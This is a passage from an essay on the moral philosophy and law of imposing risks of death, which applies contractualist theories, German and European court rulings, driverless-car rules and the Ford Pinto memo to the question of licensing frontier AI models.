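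The philosopher Michael Otsuka doubts that ignorance of a victim's identity should matter morally. In one of his examples, which Steuwer retells, a government can stop a plague only by releasing a hazard in either Florida or California. In Florida, Bob Johnson will lose his leg. In California, exactly one of 40 million people will die, someone with a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace. Each Californian's complaint is trivial when discounted by probability, yet it seems plain that Bob should lose the leg. Otsuka explains that a real person is going to die in California, and the government merely doesn't know which one. He says the same about a variant in which a giant roulette wheel, working by genuine chance, picks the Californian who will die.

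Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about the gene but not about the wheel. His view, objective ex ante contractualism, discounts each person's complaint according to the risk they actually face, regardless of what officials know. Someone in California already carries the gene, so that person's risk is 100%. Until the wheel spins, nobody faces a risk greater than one in 40 million. If the government takes Bob's leg instead, the wheel never spins, and nobody can ever tell Bob whose life he saved. Steuwer calls the carrier of the gene doomed and the wheel's victim luckless, and thinks the doomed have a much stronger complaint. On this view, the hostage in the ordinary box is also doomed and deserves protection whether or not the glass is clear.

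Rüger doubts that real chances of this kind exist, because if physics has already settled everything, all victims are doomed. Steuwer replies that chance can be real at the level at which people act. How a coin lands may depend on differences in force as small as a hundred-thousandth of a newton, but nobody can control a flip that precisely, so a person can only choose a flip with a 50% chance of heads.

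The reply may save the distinction, but it is still hard to apply. Steuwer accepts that two vaccines with the same death rate could differ morally if one kills through random mutations and the other through an inherited trait. Regulators often won't know which mechanism is at work.

### Judging by what happens

The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who defend the ex post view, answer the argument about Ann by pointing out that her agreement to Vaccine 2 rests on ignorance. The vaccine will fail at least one of the million children, and a guardian who knew the facts would refuse it for that child. Steuwer accepts this reply where the facts already exist, as with the gene. It doesn't work for the wheel, because no amount of information about the present would tell a guardian where the ball will land.

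Others judge the decision separately from the act. The decision to give Ann the riskier vaccine may be reasonable, but giving it may still wrong her if she dies. This view captures something true about how her parents might feel, but officials have to choose before they know the outcome. Suikkanen looks for a compromise in which people can object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they have to live with.

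The ex post view must also address harms that may not happen. In another of Otsuka's cases, 40 million guns point at the 40 million Californians, and each has an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, 26% that at least two do and 8% that at least three do. Steuwer finds it arbitrary to count complaints in full only when somebody is certain to be harmed, because adding a minute chance that the roulette wheel kills nobody would then make it acceptable. He suggests that ex post contractualists should instead discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that this person will be unharmed.

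Strangely, that makes the answer depend on which government decides. Suppose a chemical would save every Californian's little finger from a pollutant, but give each person an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. If the state government decides, there is a 63% chance that somebody will die, and the complaint against that outweighs the loss of a finger, so the state may not go ahead. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so if the county decides, the chance of any death there is just over 1%, and the county may go ahead. So may every other county of that size, even though each resident gets the same chemical and runs the same risk as when the state decides. An ex post regulator for the whole world could disagree with 200 national ones about an AI model in the same way, even if they all accepted the same estimate of its danger to each person.

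Jay Zameska argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that the ex post view should not treat all equal chances of death alike. Suppose you must either point a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a man and pull the trigger, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Zameska says you should destroy the box, because if it is empty, pulling the trigger would put the man at risk when there was nobody in the box whose interests could justify it.

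The argument is persuasive as an account of what you could say to the man, but it is harder to accept on behalf of somebody inside the box, who is just as real and would have no chance under this rule.

### When numbers may count

Ex ante contractualists also have difficulty with cases involving large numbers of people. Frick imagines a trapped miner whose rescue would use up money that could make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The trapped miner faces certain death and each of the others only two extra percentage points of risk, so Frick would rescue him, even though two more deaths would be expected later. With 1,000 other miners, 20 more deaths would be expected, and Frick concedes that the theory "goes too far". He says that when the number is large enough, officials must turn to other moral principles, such as avoiding a much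 greater loss of life.

Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much if it has to be supplemented with outside considerations whenever it gives a bad answer, and adds that ex post contractualists could supplement their theory in the same way. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more sympathetic to the ex ante view, and thinks it fits many cases in which saving those most at risk conflicts with saving the greatest number. John also thinks that even if the view can't be the whole ethics of risk, it identifies considerations that any such ethics needs.

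A less drastic remedy is limited aggregation. Scanlon suggested something like it, though he later wrote that his treatment of aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory part of the book (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). Voorhoeve has developed the idea. To decide whether a smaller claim is close enough in seriousness to a larger one, he asks whether the person with the smaller claim could permissibly put it first. Nobody may leave Jones in agony to watch football, so the viewers' claims don't count, however many there are. Somebody about to lose both legs might be allowed to save them instead of a stranger's life, so enough claims of that kind could outweigh a death.

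The difficulty is how to treat a small risk of a terrible harm. Steuwer thinks a 50% chance of death is close enough to certain death to be weighed against it, but a one-in-40-million chance is not. In his supporting example, you can save only one of two dying people, and one of them needs an ambulance, which has a tiny chance of hitting someone on the way. If every risk of death counted, however small, you would always have to save the other person, which seems unfair to the one who needs the ambulance.

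If the roulette wheel killed ten Californians instead of one, each would face only a one-in-4-million risk, and Steuwer would still spare Bob's leg. Most people will find that hard to accept. Steuwer replies that similar risks are everywhere, and that none of the Californians would have been allowed to sacrifice Bob's leg to escape so small a risk. He also thinks that enough expected victims would override the rule, as most people think disaster can override rights, but he does not say how many victims that would take.

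The COVID-19 lockdowns gave critics of contractualism another argument. Suppose that without a strict lockdown, each old person runs a high risk of dying and so losing 5 units of well-being. With a lockdown, each young person runs a similar risk of losing 0.1 units a year for 49 years through missed schooling and recurring depression. Taken alone, each yearly loss is a fiftieth as bad as a death and seems too small to count against one, so the lockdown should go ahead. But over a lifetime each young person stands to lose 4.9 units, almost as much as an old person, and since there are more young people than old, the lockdown then looks wrong. The critics say that a contractualist must either ignore a large number of nearly equal losses or let small harms outweigh deaths.

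The best reply is that contractualists should compare whole lives. All 49 losses fall on the same person, so they can be added up without adding across people. The critics are right that officials would then make much the same estimates as a cost-benefit analyst, and that "small harms don't count" would no longer be a useful slogan. If a long pause in AI development cost each person a little income every year, officials would likewise have to add up each person's losses over a lifetime.

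The critics also think contractualism is bad for liberty. In an epidemic anyone may infect anyone else, so each person's claim to protection is a reason to confine everyone else. Some contractualists have accepted that universal lockdown is the starting point and that people must negotiate their way out of it. The same reasoning, applied to every cold, would keep kindergartens permanently closed. An ex ante contractualist can avoid this conclusion by discounting the remote danger from a cold and treating confinement as a serious complaint in itself. But someone who refuses to weigh anything lesser against a possible death cannot give this reply.

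### Two ways to reach 80 million deaths

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so applying their views here requires some extrapolation. Suppose a regulator must choose between two AI models with the same benefits. One, the gamble, has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise kills nobody. The other, the toll, is certain to kill 1% of people, picked at random. Both carry 80 million expected deaths and give every person a 1% risk of being killed.

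| View | What counts against the gamble | What counts against the toll | Harder to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected deaths | 80 million deaths | 80 million deaths | Neither |
| Frick's ex ante view | A 1% risk for each person | A 1% risk for each person | Neither |
| Steuwer's view, if chance picks the toll's victims after release | A 1% risk for each person | A 1% risk for each person | Neither |
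| Steuwer's view, if an existing trait picks them | A 1% risk for each person | Certain death for 80 million people | The toll |
| Ex post view with discounting | A 1% chance that the worst-off person dies | Certainty that the worst-off person dies | The toll |

The fourth row would apply if, for example, the model led to the release of a pathogen that killed only people with a particular gene. Those 80 million people are alive today, and approving the model would doom them.

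The table treats the gamble as a matter of real chance, like the wheel, and that may be wrong. Perhaps a finished model either will kill everyone or won't, and the 1% only measures how unsure its engineers are. Approval would then either doom everyone or endanger no one. Steuwer's method of describing the victim by a fact that settles their fate doesn't help, because nobody knows whether there would be any victims. Continuing to use the 1% would discount the complaints of people who may be doomed, and his theory was designed to avoid such discounting.

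The last row follows from Steuwer's case of a gas with a one-in-40-million chance of killing every Californian. In the gamble, as with the gas, everyone shares the same fate, so even the worst-off person has only a small chance of dying. An ex post contractualist who wants to treat the two models alike has to add up 8 billion discounted complaints, and Steuwer asks why the football fans' complaints could not then be added up as well. That question is hard to answer when the risk is one in 40 million. But a 1% risk of death is far more serious than missing part of a match, so a believer in limited aggregation could count it against a certain death. The gamble's 8 billion complaints would then balance the toll's 80 million, making the two models equal again.

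Endörfer's version of the ex post view gives full weight only to foreseeable harm. He describes this as harm where each of *n* people faces roughly a 1-in-*n* risk or, in other words, where somebody will almost certainly be hurt. The two descriptions agree for falling aircraft parts but not for the gamble, where each person's risk is 80 million times the 1-in-*n* level, yet there is a 99% chance that nobody gets hurt.

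Zameska's distinction between the man and the box gives no reason to treat the models differently, because everyone they threaten already exists. It would matter if the regulator also wanted to count future generations, who will exist only if humanity survives. The argument about the box suggests that they should count for less than the living.

Wherever these views separate the two models, they favour the gamble. A regulator who followed them would rather risk human extinction than accept 80 million certain deaths. People who worry most about extinction would say the opposite, because they think the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of everyone alive and so deserves extra weight. Contractualists have trouble giving it extra weight, because each person can die only once and nobody can complain on behalf of the species. They might still say that people have a personal interest in what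 survives them, including their children, their country and their unfinished work. James allows that an interest in the kind of society one lives in can support an individual's objection. Such interests would strengthen everybody's complaint against the gamble, though it is hard to say by how much.

### When the people at risk gain nothing

So far the benefits have been the same on both sides. Suppose the gamble would also lower everyone's chance of dying early from disease by three percentage points. Everyone's prospects would then improve by two points overall, and the release would be acceptable on Frick's view for the same reason Vaccine 2 is.

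But suppose that only a billion people will ever get the new medicine. Their chance of survival still rises by two percentage points, while the other 7 billion people face a 1% risk of death and gain nothing. When we compare people one at a time, someone who would lose two points from a ban has a stronger complaint than someone who would lose one point from the release. So the release is still justified on the ex ante view, although the model is expected to save 30 million people and kill 80 million, and a regulator who added up expected deaths would reject it. Taken strictly, the view would justify the release for the sake of a single known patient who will certainly die without it, since that patient has more at stake than anyone else. This is the trapped miner case again on a much larger scale, and Frick would presumably appeal to his other principles long before that point.

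The 7 billion are in the position of Waisman's fishers, and paying them is one way to answer their complaint. Endörfer asks what is owed to Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, who supports the ex ante view, would allow air travel only if airlines take due care and anyone who is hurt can claim compensation. Yunmeng Cai similarly requires a guarantee that payment will reasonably reduce the harm victims suffer.

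Endörfer agrees that Jeb should be paid but thinks the ex ante view can't explain why. On that view, Jeb can complain only about the risk, so he is owed compensation only for the risk. Suppose that fair compensation for losing an arm is $1 million. Compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of losing one is then $1. Giving $1 to each of the 10 million people under flight paths costs $10 million, the same as giving $1 million to each of the ten who are likely to be hit, but Jeb gets only $1 for his lost arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

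An ex ante contractualist could reply that people in Jeb's position would rather have the insurance than the dollar, so a principle that pays the injured gives everyone better prospects than one that pays everyone in advance. That seems right for most people, but it makes Jeb's claim depend on people's preference for insurance rather than on the loss of his arm. The ex post view explains his claim more directly, because compensation reduces the complaint that counted against allowing the flights. Compensation also makes the ex post view less restrictive than its critics suppose, since aircraft may fly if the injured receive enough.

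Compensating people after the event would work badly under either model of AI risk. The toll's victims would be dead, although their families could receive something. If the gamble went wrong, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so it would have to be paid beforehand. At EPA's figure of $10.70 per person for a one-in-a-million risk, paying 7 billion people would cost about $75 billion, which a successful industry might conceivably afford. For a 1% risk, the same rate gives $107,000 each and a total of $749 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. That estimate is doubtful, because EPA's figure comes from people who were paid to run much smaller risks.

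## The case that the state may not trade lives

In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had arranged the telephone call he wanted. The incident came sixteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and pushed Germany to decide what its air force should do about a hijacked plane. The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down such a plane.

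The power was a last resort. The air force first had to monitor the aircraft and try to warn and reroute it. It could then force the plane off course, threaten to shoot, or fire warning shots. The minister could order it shot down only if the circumstances showed that somebody meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. The Act did not require a minimum number of people to be in danger on the ground.

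Six people who often flew challenged the Act, and the German Federal Constitutional Court declared the power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One of the Court's reasons was that the constitution lets soldiers help in a disaster but does not let them use military weapons to do so. The full court relaxed that rule in 2012 but left in place the more important part of the judgment, which concerned human dignity.

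The German constitution lets parliament limit the right to life by statute, but it lets no one limit human dignity. The Court reasoned that because a person must be alive to have dignity, a statute that permits killing must also respect dignity, which requires that the state not treat anyone as a mere object. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. A state that shoots the plane down also treats them as objects, because they are "killed as a means to save others". The hijackers, however, could turn back at any time, and holding them responsible for what they choose to do respects their dignity. The Court therefore had no dignity objection to shooting down a plane that carries only attackers or no one at all.

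The number of people saved made no difference to the Court. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means to do so, and it owes the passengers protection too. The Court rejected the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also said that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left, so it did not matter that the passengers would supposedly die within minutes anyway.

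Some lawyers had argued that citizens must give up their lives if nothing else can save the community from an attack aimed at destroying it. The Court left that question open because the Act dealt with accidents and crimes that did not threaten the existence of the state. A government might therefore use this argument to justify bombing a data centre with innocent staff inside to stop an AI system from destroying society. The argument would be of less use to an official deciding whether to license the system, since the licence would help create the danger.

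### The passengers who would die anyway

The judgment is hardest to defend when the passengers are doomed anyway. Suppose an airliner carrying 150 people is ten minutes from a stadium holding 50,000. Shooting it down would take ten minutes of life from each passenger, while letting it hit would take decades from each spectator who dies. Even a contractualist, who compares individual losses without adding them up, could favour shooting to save a single spectator. Adler's method would also give a ten-minute loss very little weight. The Court would still forbid shooting, so its position is stricter than an objection to aggregation.

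It is also doubtful that the air force would be using the passengers as a means, because its plan would work just as well if they were not on board. A kidnapper does use a hostage, because his plan depends on having one.

The Court's defenders can answer that the state can treat people as objects without making use of them. An official who decides that ten minutes of a person's life are too few to count is ranking lives by how long they have left, and it is hard to see why that reasoning would not extend to a patient with a week to live. This worry is fair, but the passengers are on board a plane that is about to kill other people, whereas a patient's situation does not normally endanger anyone else.

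A better reply is that the minister may misjudge a hijacking, and Parliament can't write a statute that applies only when the minister is right. An association of pilots told the Court that fighter pilots can't get very close to a suspicious aircraft, and that a hijacker's aims generally remain uncertain until the end. Cabin crew pointed out that messages from the cabin pass through several people before they reach the minister, while the situation on board may change in seconds. Passengers may also overpower the hijackers, as may have happened on the fourth plane on 11 September.

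That is a good reason to deny ministers the power, though it doesn't fully support the Court's principle. The Court found it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that the Court would have ruled the same way without the uncertainties. It left open how criminal law should treat somebody who gave or carried out the order anyway, so a pilot might escape punishment for an act that no law may permit in advance.

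### A reactor and a particle collider

The same court had been more permissive in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 the authorities gave a first partial permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar in western Germany. This type of reactor produces plutonium as well as using it. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A higher court thought that parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology, and sent the question to the Constitutional Court.

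The Constitutional Court upheld the law. The Atomic Energy Act required operators to take every necessary precaution in the light of current science and technology. It permitted no remaining damage, but it did allow a licence when nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. Lawyers call this remaining possibility the residual risk. The acceptable probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still as the possible harm became more serious. Whether breeder reactors were worth building was a political decision for which judges had no legal criteria, although parliament might have to reconsider if new dangers came to light. Engineers finished the reactor but never ran it.

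The rule about probability looks like a calculation of expected deaths. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills ten people, which is 0.001 expected deaths. If the acceptable probability fell in exact proportion to the number of people killed, the limit for an accident that killed everyone would be:

0.001 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = about 1 in 8 trillion

The Court gave no ratio, and the law may not depend on proportions at all. But under a limit like this, officials would count expected deaths without weighing them against the benefits, whereas Goodin's official weighs the two. The limit would rule out Häggström's one-in-a-million model however many lives its drugs might save.

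The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) later applied the Kalkar principles to a case about the new particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the collider would create black holes that could destroy the Earth in less than five years. She wanted Germany, a CERN member state, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until somebody had disproved the danger by experiment.

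Three judges ruled against her but set a demanding standard. Harm on an "apocalyptic" scale must be practically excluded according to the current state of science and technology. If scientists are seriously discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or experts can't fully rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is itself taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop. A merely hypothetical chain of events belongs to the residual risk that everybody has to live with, since otherwise large experiments in basic research would hardly be possible.

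The complaint failed because the woman hadn't shown how the disaster could happen, and the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from doing so. Most physicists thought they had refuted the scenario. Cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and certain dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

A complaint about frontier AI would have stronger support. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the warnings come from the people building the systems. Frontier AI also has no natural precedent, like the cosmic rays, to suggest that it is safe. Still, the Constitutional Court leaves the assessment of disputed science to the government, provided the government has gathered information as widely as possible. A government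 that looked carefully at the evidence and found an AI catastrophe far-fetched would probably win.

### What separates the airliner from the reactor

The hijacked plane differs from the reactor because using the power to shoot it down would eventually mean aiming at particular people. The difference does not depend on whether the victims can be identified in advance. The six complainants in 2006 were frequent flyers with a tiny chance of ever being on a hijacked plane, and the Court struck down the power before anyone could name a victim. This reasoning is close to Frick's test, which requires a policy to be justifiable at every stage. Licensing an AI model would not normally require anyone to aim at particular people, even if the danger is extinction and the possible victims are therefore known in advance.

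It may matter more that the air force would be killing people, while the reactor authority only allows somebody else to do something dangerous. German law treats these differently. In a 2021 order on climate change, the Federal Constitutional Court described an "essential difference" between rights against interference by the state, which prohibit particular acts, and the state's duties of protection, which are unspecified and leave parliament a good deal of freedom to decide how to fulfil them.

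A regulator who licenses a private developer's model would be on the same side of this line as the reactor. But in a 1979 decision on another nuclear plant, at Mülheim-Kärlich, the Court held that a state which licenses such a plant shares responsibility for the danger, and that judges should apply standards no less strict than those for direct interference. If a ministry ran the model itself, it could hardly claim to be only permitting the risk. Whether withholding a life-saving model is morally like killing is a separate dispute.

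The difference between permitting and killing also can't be the whole explanation, because Kalkar limited what the authorities could permit. The Atomic Energy Act allowed uncertainty about whether there would be any damage, but not damage itself. An official could not have licensed a reactor that was sure to kill a hundred villagers on the ground that the operator would be the one killing them.

The remaining difference is how certain the deaths are. Shooting down an airliner almost always kills everyone on board, whereas a well-built reactor will probably kill nobody. The 2006 judgment makes a similar distinction when discussing falling wreckage. Debris might kill people on the ground even when only attackers are on board, but that possibility did not make the power invalid in such cases. According to evidence given to the Court, officials should hold fire when they are certain that debris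 would hurt people in a densely populated area.

The certainty that people will die does not by itself make a state's act unconstitutional. Germany licenses cars although well over 2,000 people die on its roads every year, and nobody thinks this makes driving licences unconstitutional. Shooting down the airliner combines certain death with a deliberate act against particular people who cannot escape, and none of these features seems to be enough on its own.

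The German standards would prohibit both hypothetical models from the previous section. The toll would be unlawful because the state would be accepting certain deaths, and the gamble because a 1% chance of killing everyone is far from "practically excluded". Contractualists who distinguished between the two, by contrast, preferred the gamble. Häggström's one-in-a-million model is a harder case, because the Court has never put a number on "practically excluded" and nobody knows how to verify such a low risk for a frontier model.

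### Rules for driverless cars

Germany has faced a version of this problem with automated driving, which is supposed to save lives overall. In 2016 the transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. The 20 rules in its 2017 report put the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations. Under these rules, officials may license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, unavoidable remaining risks do not bar the technology's introduction, which may even be a moral duty.

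The rules are stricter about what a car does when it can't avoid hitting somebody. Manufacturers must program it to damage property or injure animals instead of people. They may not program it to choose between people by age, sex or health, or to offset victims against one another. But the rule's next sentence says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The two sentences seem to conflict, because a car programmed to reduce injuries will sometimes hit one person to avoid hitting five, which looks much like offsetting. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, the interviewer asked commission member Christoph Lütge whether this contradicted the airliner judgment. He answered that the plane contains real, identifiable people, while the programmers set a general policy without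 knowing who the victims will be.

This explains the programmer's position fairly well, but the Aviation Security Act was also a general policy, and parliament did not know who would be on the plane. A stronger defence is that the software lowers the risk for nearly everyone who uses the roads, and that no official picks out a person to kill. Lütge also set a limit on counting, holding that a car should not fatally injure one person to avoid merely grazing several, and believers in limited aggregation would agree.

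The commission did not think a programmer could settle every dilemma in advance. In its view, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame, because a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. A general rule written beforehand can't take those circumstances into account. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits the report with paving the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

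A positive balance of risks would be a much easier standard for frontier AI to meet than the one in the CERN case. A regulator who considered only the balance could approve the version of the gamble that also prevents more deaths from disease than it risks, but a regulator who had to rule out an apocalypse could not. The comparison with driving is also imperfect, because an automated car replaces a human driver who was already endangering the same people on the same roads, whereas a frontier model would add a new kind of danger while reducing an old one.

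Another of the commission's rules forbids those who create the risks of road traffic from sacrificing people who have no part in it. A similar rule for AI would protect people who bear the risk of a model but get nothing from it. The ex ante view protects these people rather poorly.

### The duty to protect life under European law

Germany is also one of the 46 states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2, which protects the right to life, forbids the state to take life except in narrow circumstances, such as when force is absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence. The European Court of Human Rights has also interpreted the article as requiring states to protect people from others.

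The state's duty to protect life has limits. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The Strasbourg court said that the police must act when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. But because the police have limited resources and must set priorities, the duty must not place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. The court found no violation of the right to life.

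*Finogenov and Others v Russia* (2011) concerned both parts of Article 2. In October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and rigged it with explosives. After three days, Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. They freed most of the hostages, but at least 125, about one in seven, died.

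The court accepted that the gas could kill, but it did not find the decision to use it disproportionate, because there was a real threat of mass death, the authorities had very little time, and the gas left the hostages a high chance of survival. The court judged the rescue much more severely. Officials had days to prepare for it, but the evacuation started late, medical teams lacked information, and many victims got no proper treatment at the scene. The court therefore found that Russia had violated Article 2 by planning the rescue poorly. It found a further violation in Russia's failure to investigate properly.

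The decision about the gas can be reconciled with the airliner judgment, even though in both cases the state attacks a place full of innocent people to save lives. The Russian forces were trying to save the hostages themselves. If the authorities were right about the explosives, each hostage had better prospects with the gas than without it, as in Frick's second vaccine case. The airline passengers would have been killed to save other people, with no chance of survival.

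*Finogenov* also suggests that a court might give an AI regulator considerable leeway over an urgent decision and much less over preparations it had time to make. A regulator that had to decide in a weekend whether to withdraw a dangerous model could expect some sympathy if the decision went wrong, but less if it had known for years that it might face such a decision and had no plan for it.

### Whether human rights law requires states to regulate AI

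People who argue that states must regulate AI's catastrophic risks extend this duty from armed men to dangerous technology. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul two years after an expert report had warned of the danger, burying nearby houses and killing 39 people. The Strasbourg court held that Article 2 applies to any activity, public or private, that may put life at risk, and above all to dangerous industrial activities. States must have rules for licensing and supervising these activities, and must tell the public about the risks.

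In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights weakened the defence that nobody has proved frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy* concerned an area near Naples, home to almost three million people, where criminal groups had dumped and burned waste for decades. The applicants did not have to show that the pollution had caused any particular illness. The court held that Italy had to act against a sufficiently serious and genuine risk even though scientists were unsure of its exact effects, a conclusion in keeping with the precautionary principle.

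If these cases apply to AI, a government that has heard serious warnings must have some system for assessing dangerous models and some power to stop them. It would not have to take measures that impose a disproportionate burden. Independent testing before release is a small burden compared with the possible loss, so a court could reasonably expect it. A permanent ban on frontier AI would be a far greater burden, and it is very unlikely that Article 2 requires one.

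The argument is stronger as an account of what governments ought to do than as a basis for suing them. People near Naples could point to real pollution where they lived. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a case about Swiss climate policy, the Strasbourg court allowed an association to sue but rejected complaints from four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough to set them apart. Extinction would affect everyone equally, so an individual might struggle to show any special danger. The court also usually rules after people have died, which would be too late. And many leading developers are in the United States, which is not a party to the Convention. A European government could keep their models off its market but could not stop them from training new ones.

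Article 2 also gives little support to patients who would benefit from a faster release. In *Hristozov and Others v Bulgaria* (2012), people with terminal cancer wanted an experimental drug that no country had authorised. The court held that the right to life did not oblige Bulgaria to let them have it. The case would be even weaker for a patient waiting for a treatment that a delayed AI model might discover.

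## Why a developer's weighing may differ from a regulator's

Suppose a regulator and an AI developer study the same model and agree that releasing it would cause 8,000 expected deaths and prevent 20,000. Someone might think the regulator may approve the model on that basis but the developer may not release it for the same reason. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, that person must be objecting to who is acting on them.

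People who hold this view can point to four differences. The developer makes money if it decides that the benefits justify the expected deaths. The people it endangers never gave it authority to decide for them, and they can't vote it out if it decides badly. It also can't tax those who gain to compensate those who lose. Some of these differences might be reasons for a company not to weigh deaths against benefits at all, while others only suggest that someone else should make the final decision.

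### What a public role permits

Nagel (1978), in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, explains why an official might be allowed to do things that a private person may not. He thinks morality has two parts. One tells us to bring about the best results. The other concerns our own actions. It forbids certain ways of treating people, and it leaves us free to live our own lives without constantly serving the general good. Institutions have no private lives to protect, and they act for masses of people, so Nagel thinks that, within limits, "public decisions will be justifiably more consequentialist than private ones". Goodin reaches a similar view from the duties of office, but Nagel is not a utilitarian.

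Taxation is one of Nagel's examples. A man who earns $2,000 a year commits robbery if he takes a wallet at gunpoint from a man who earns $100,000. But Nagel considers it legitimate for the government to tax the richer man by withholding part of his salary, under threat of prison, and to spend the money on food stamps for the poorer one. Conscription is a starker case, because a state may sometimes force a man to fight a war, even though his neighbour may not force him to help fight a gang that is robbing them both.

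Nagel does not base any of this on consent. He calls it "a desperate measure" to claim that people have agreed to be taxed because they vote or use public services. The legislature's authority has other grounds, including that voters can remove it and constitutional rights limit its power. Officials also have to be impartial in a way that private people don't.

A company's place in this scheme is unclear. Nagel writes mainly about states, though he extends some of the argument to universities, charities and political parties. A large developer is impersonal and affects millions of people, as a state does, but it favours its owners by design and has no constitution to protect outsiders from it. It therefore may not share the state's freedom. Its executives can't appeal to a duty to shareholders either. Nagel points out that joining the Mafia doesn't give a hired killer a duty to murder gamblers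 who can't pay their debts.

This gives officials more latitude than companies, but all the examples involve coercion. A developer that releases a risky model doesn't force anyone to do anything, and private individuals expose strangers to small risks every day. So the argument about taxation isn't enough by itself to determine whether a company may impose a risk of death.

### Where designers and regulators think alike

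In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whose attitude to risk a machine should follow when it decides on somebody's behalf. In one of her cases, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble only by its average result, must choose the second, because it saves 1.5 lives on average. They must choose it even if the chance of success is only 34%. Many human coordinators would save the one person instead, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that.

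The designer of the machine has to settle many such choices at once. Over 100 independent emergencies, the cautious rule saves exactly 100 people, while the risky rule saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma describes a similar case in which a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 repetitions, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. A driver who faces the choice once may reasonably want to rule out killing two people, but a designer or regulator who is equally cautious should expect about 100 more deaths over those repetitions.

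On this argument, a company designing a machine is in the same position as the regulator, and only the individual user may be more cautious. That counts against a sharp distinction between public and private bodies, at least for ordinary mistakes. If a model gives medical advice to millions of people, its developer has as good a reason as a regulator to consider the total harms and benefits.

Neither a developer nor a regulator can use Thoma's argument to justify being risk-neutral about extinction, because the argument depends on there being many independent cases in which good and bad luck roughly cancel out. If each of 100 releases has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one does is 63%, and there would be no later releases to make up for it. But a regulator sees every company's releases, so it can add up a danger that each company sees only in part.

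### Profit and the Pinto memo

A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear a case against it, even if she would decide fairly. The objection to a developer that weighs deaths against its own product's benefits is much the same, and for half a century the standard example has been the Ford Pinto. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap safety improvements to this small car because an internal cost-benefit analysis "said it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner". The law firm Beasley Allen tells the story in the same way, using the figures from a Ford memo:

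| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the changes | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The costs are nearly three times the benefits, and Beasley Allen concludes that Ford put its profits above human life.

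Ford's safety engineers wrote the memo in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to support Ford's objection to a proposed rule on fuel leaks. It dealt with fires after rollovers in vehicles from all manufacturers, whereas the Pinto became notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. Oxford University Press's *Cost-benefit analysis*, a page of teaching materials, also describes it as a memo that Ford sent to NHTSA. Ford took the memo's value of a life from NHTSA. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, a chapter in an engineering ethics textbook, gives the agency's 1972 estimate as $200,725, which Ford rounded down.

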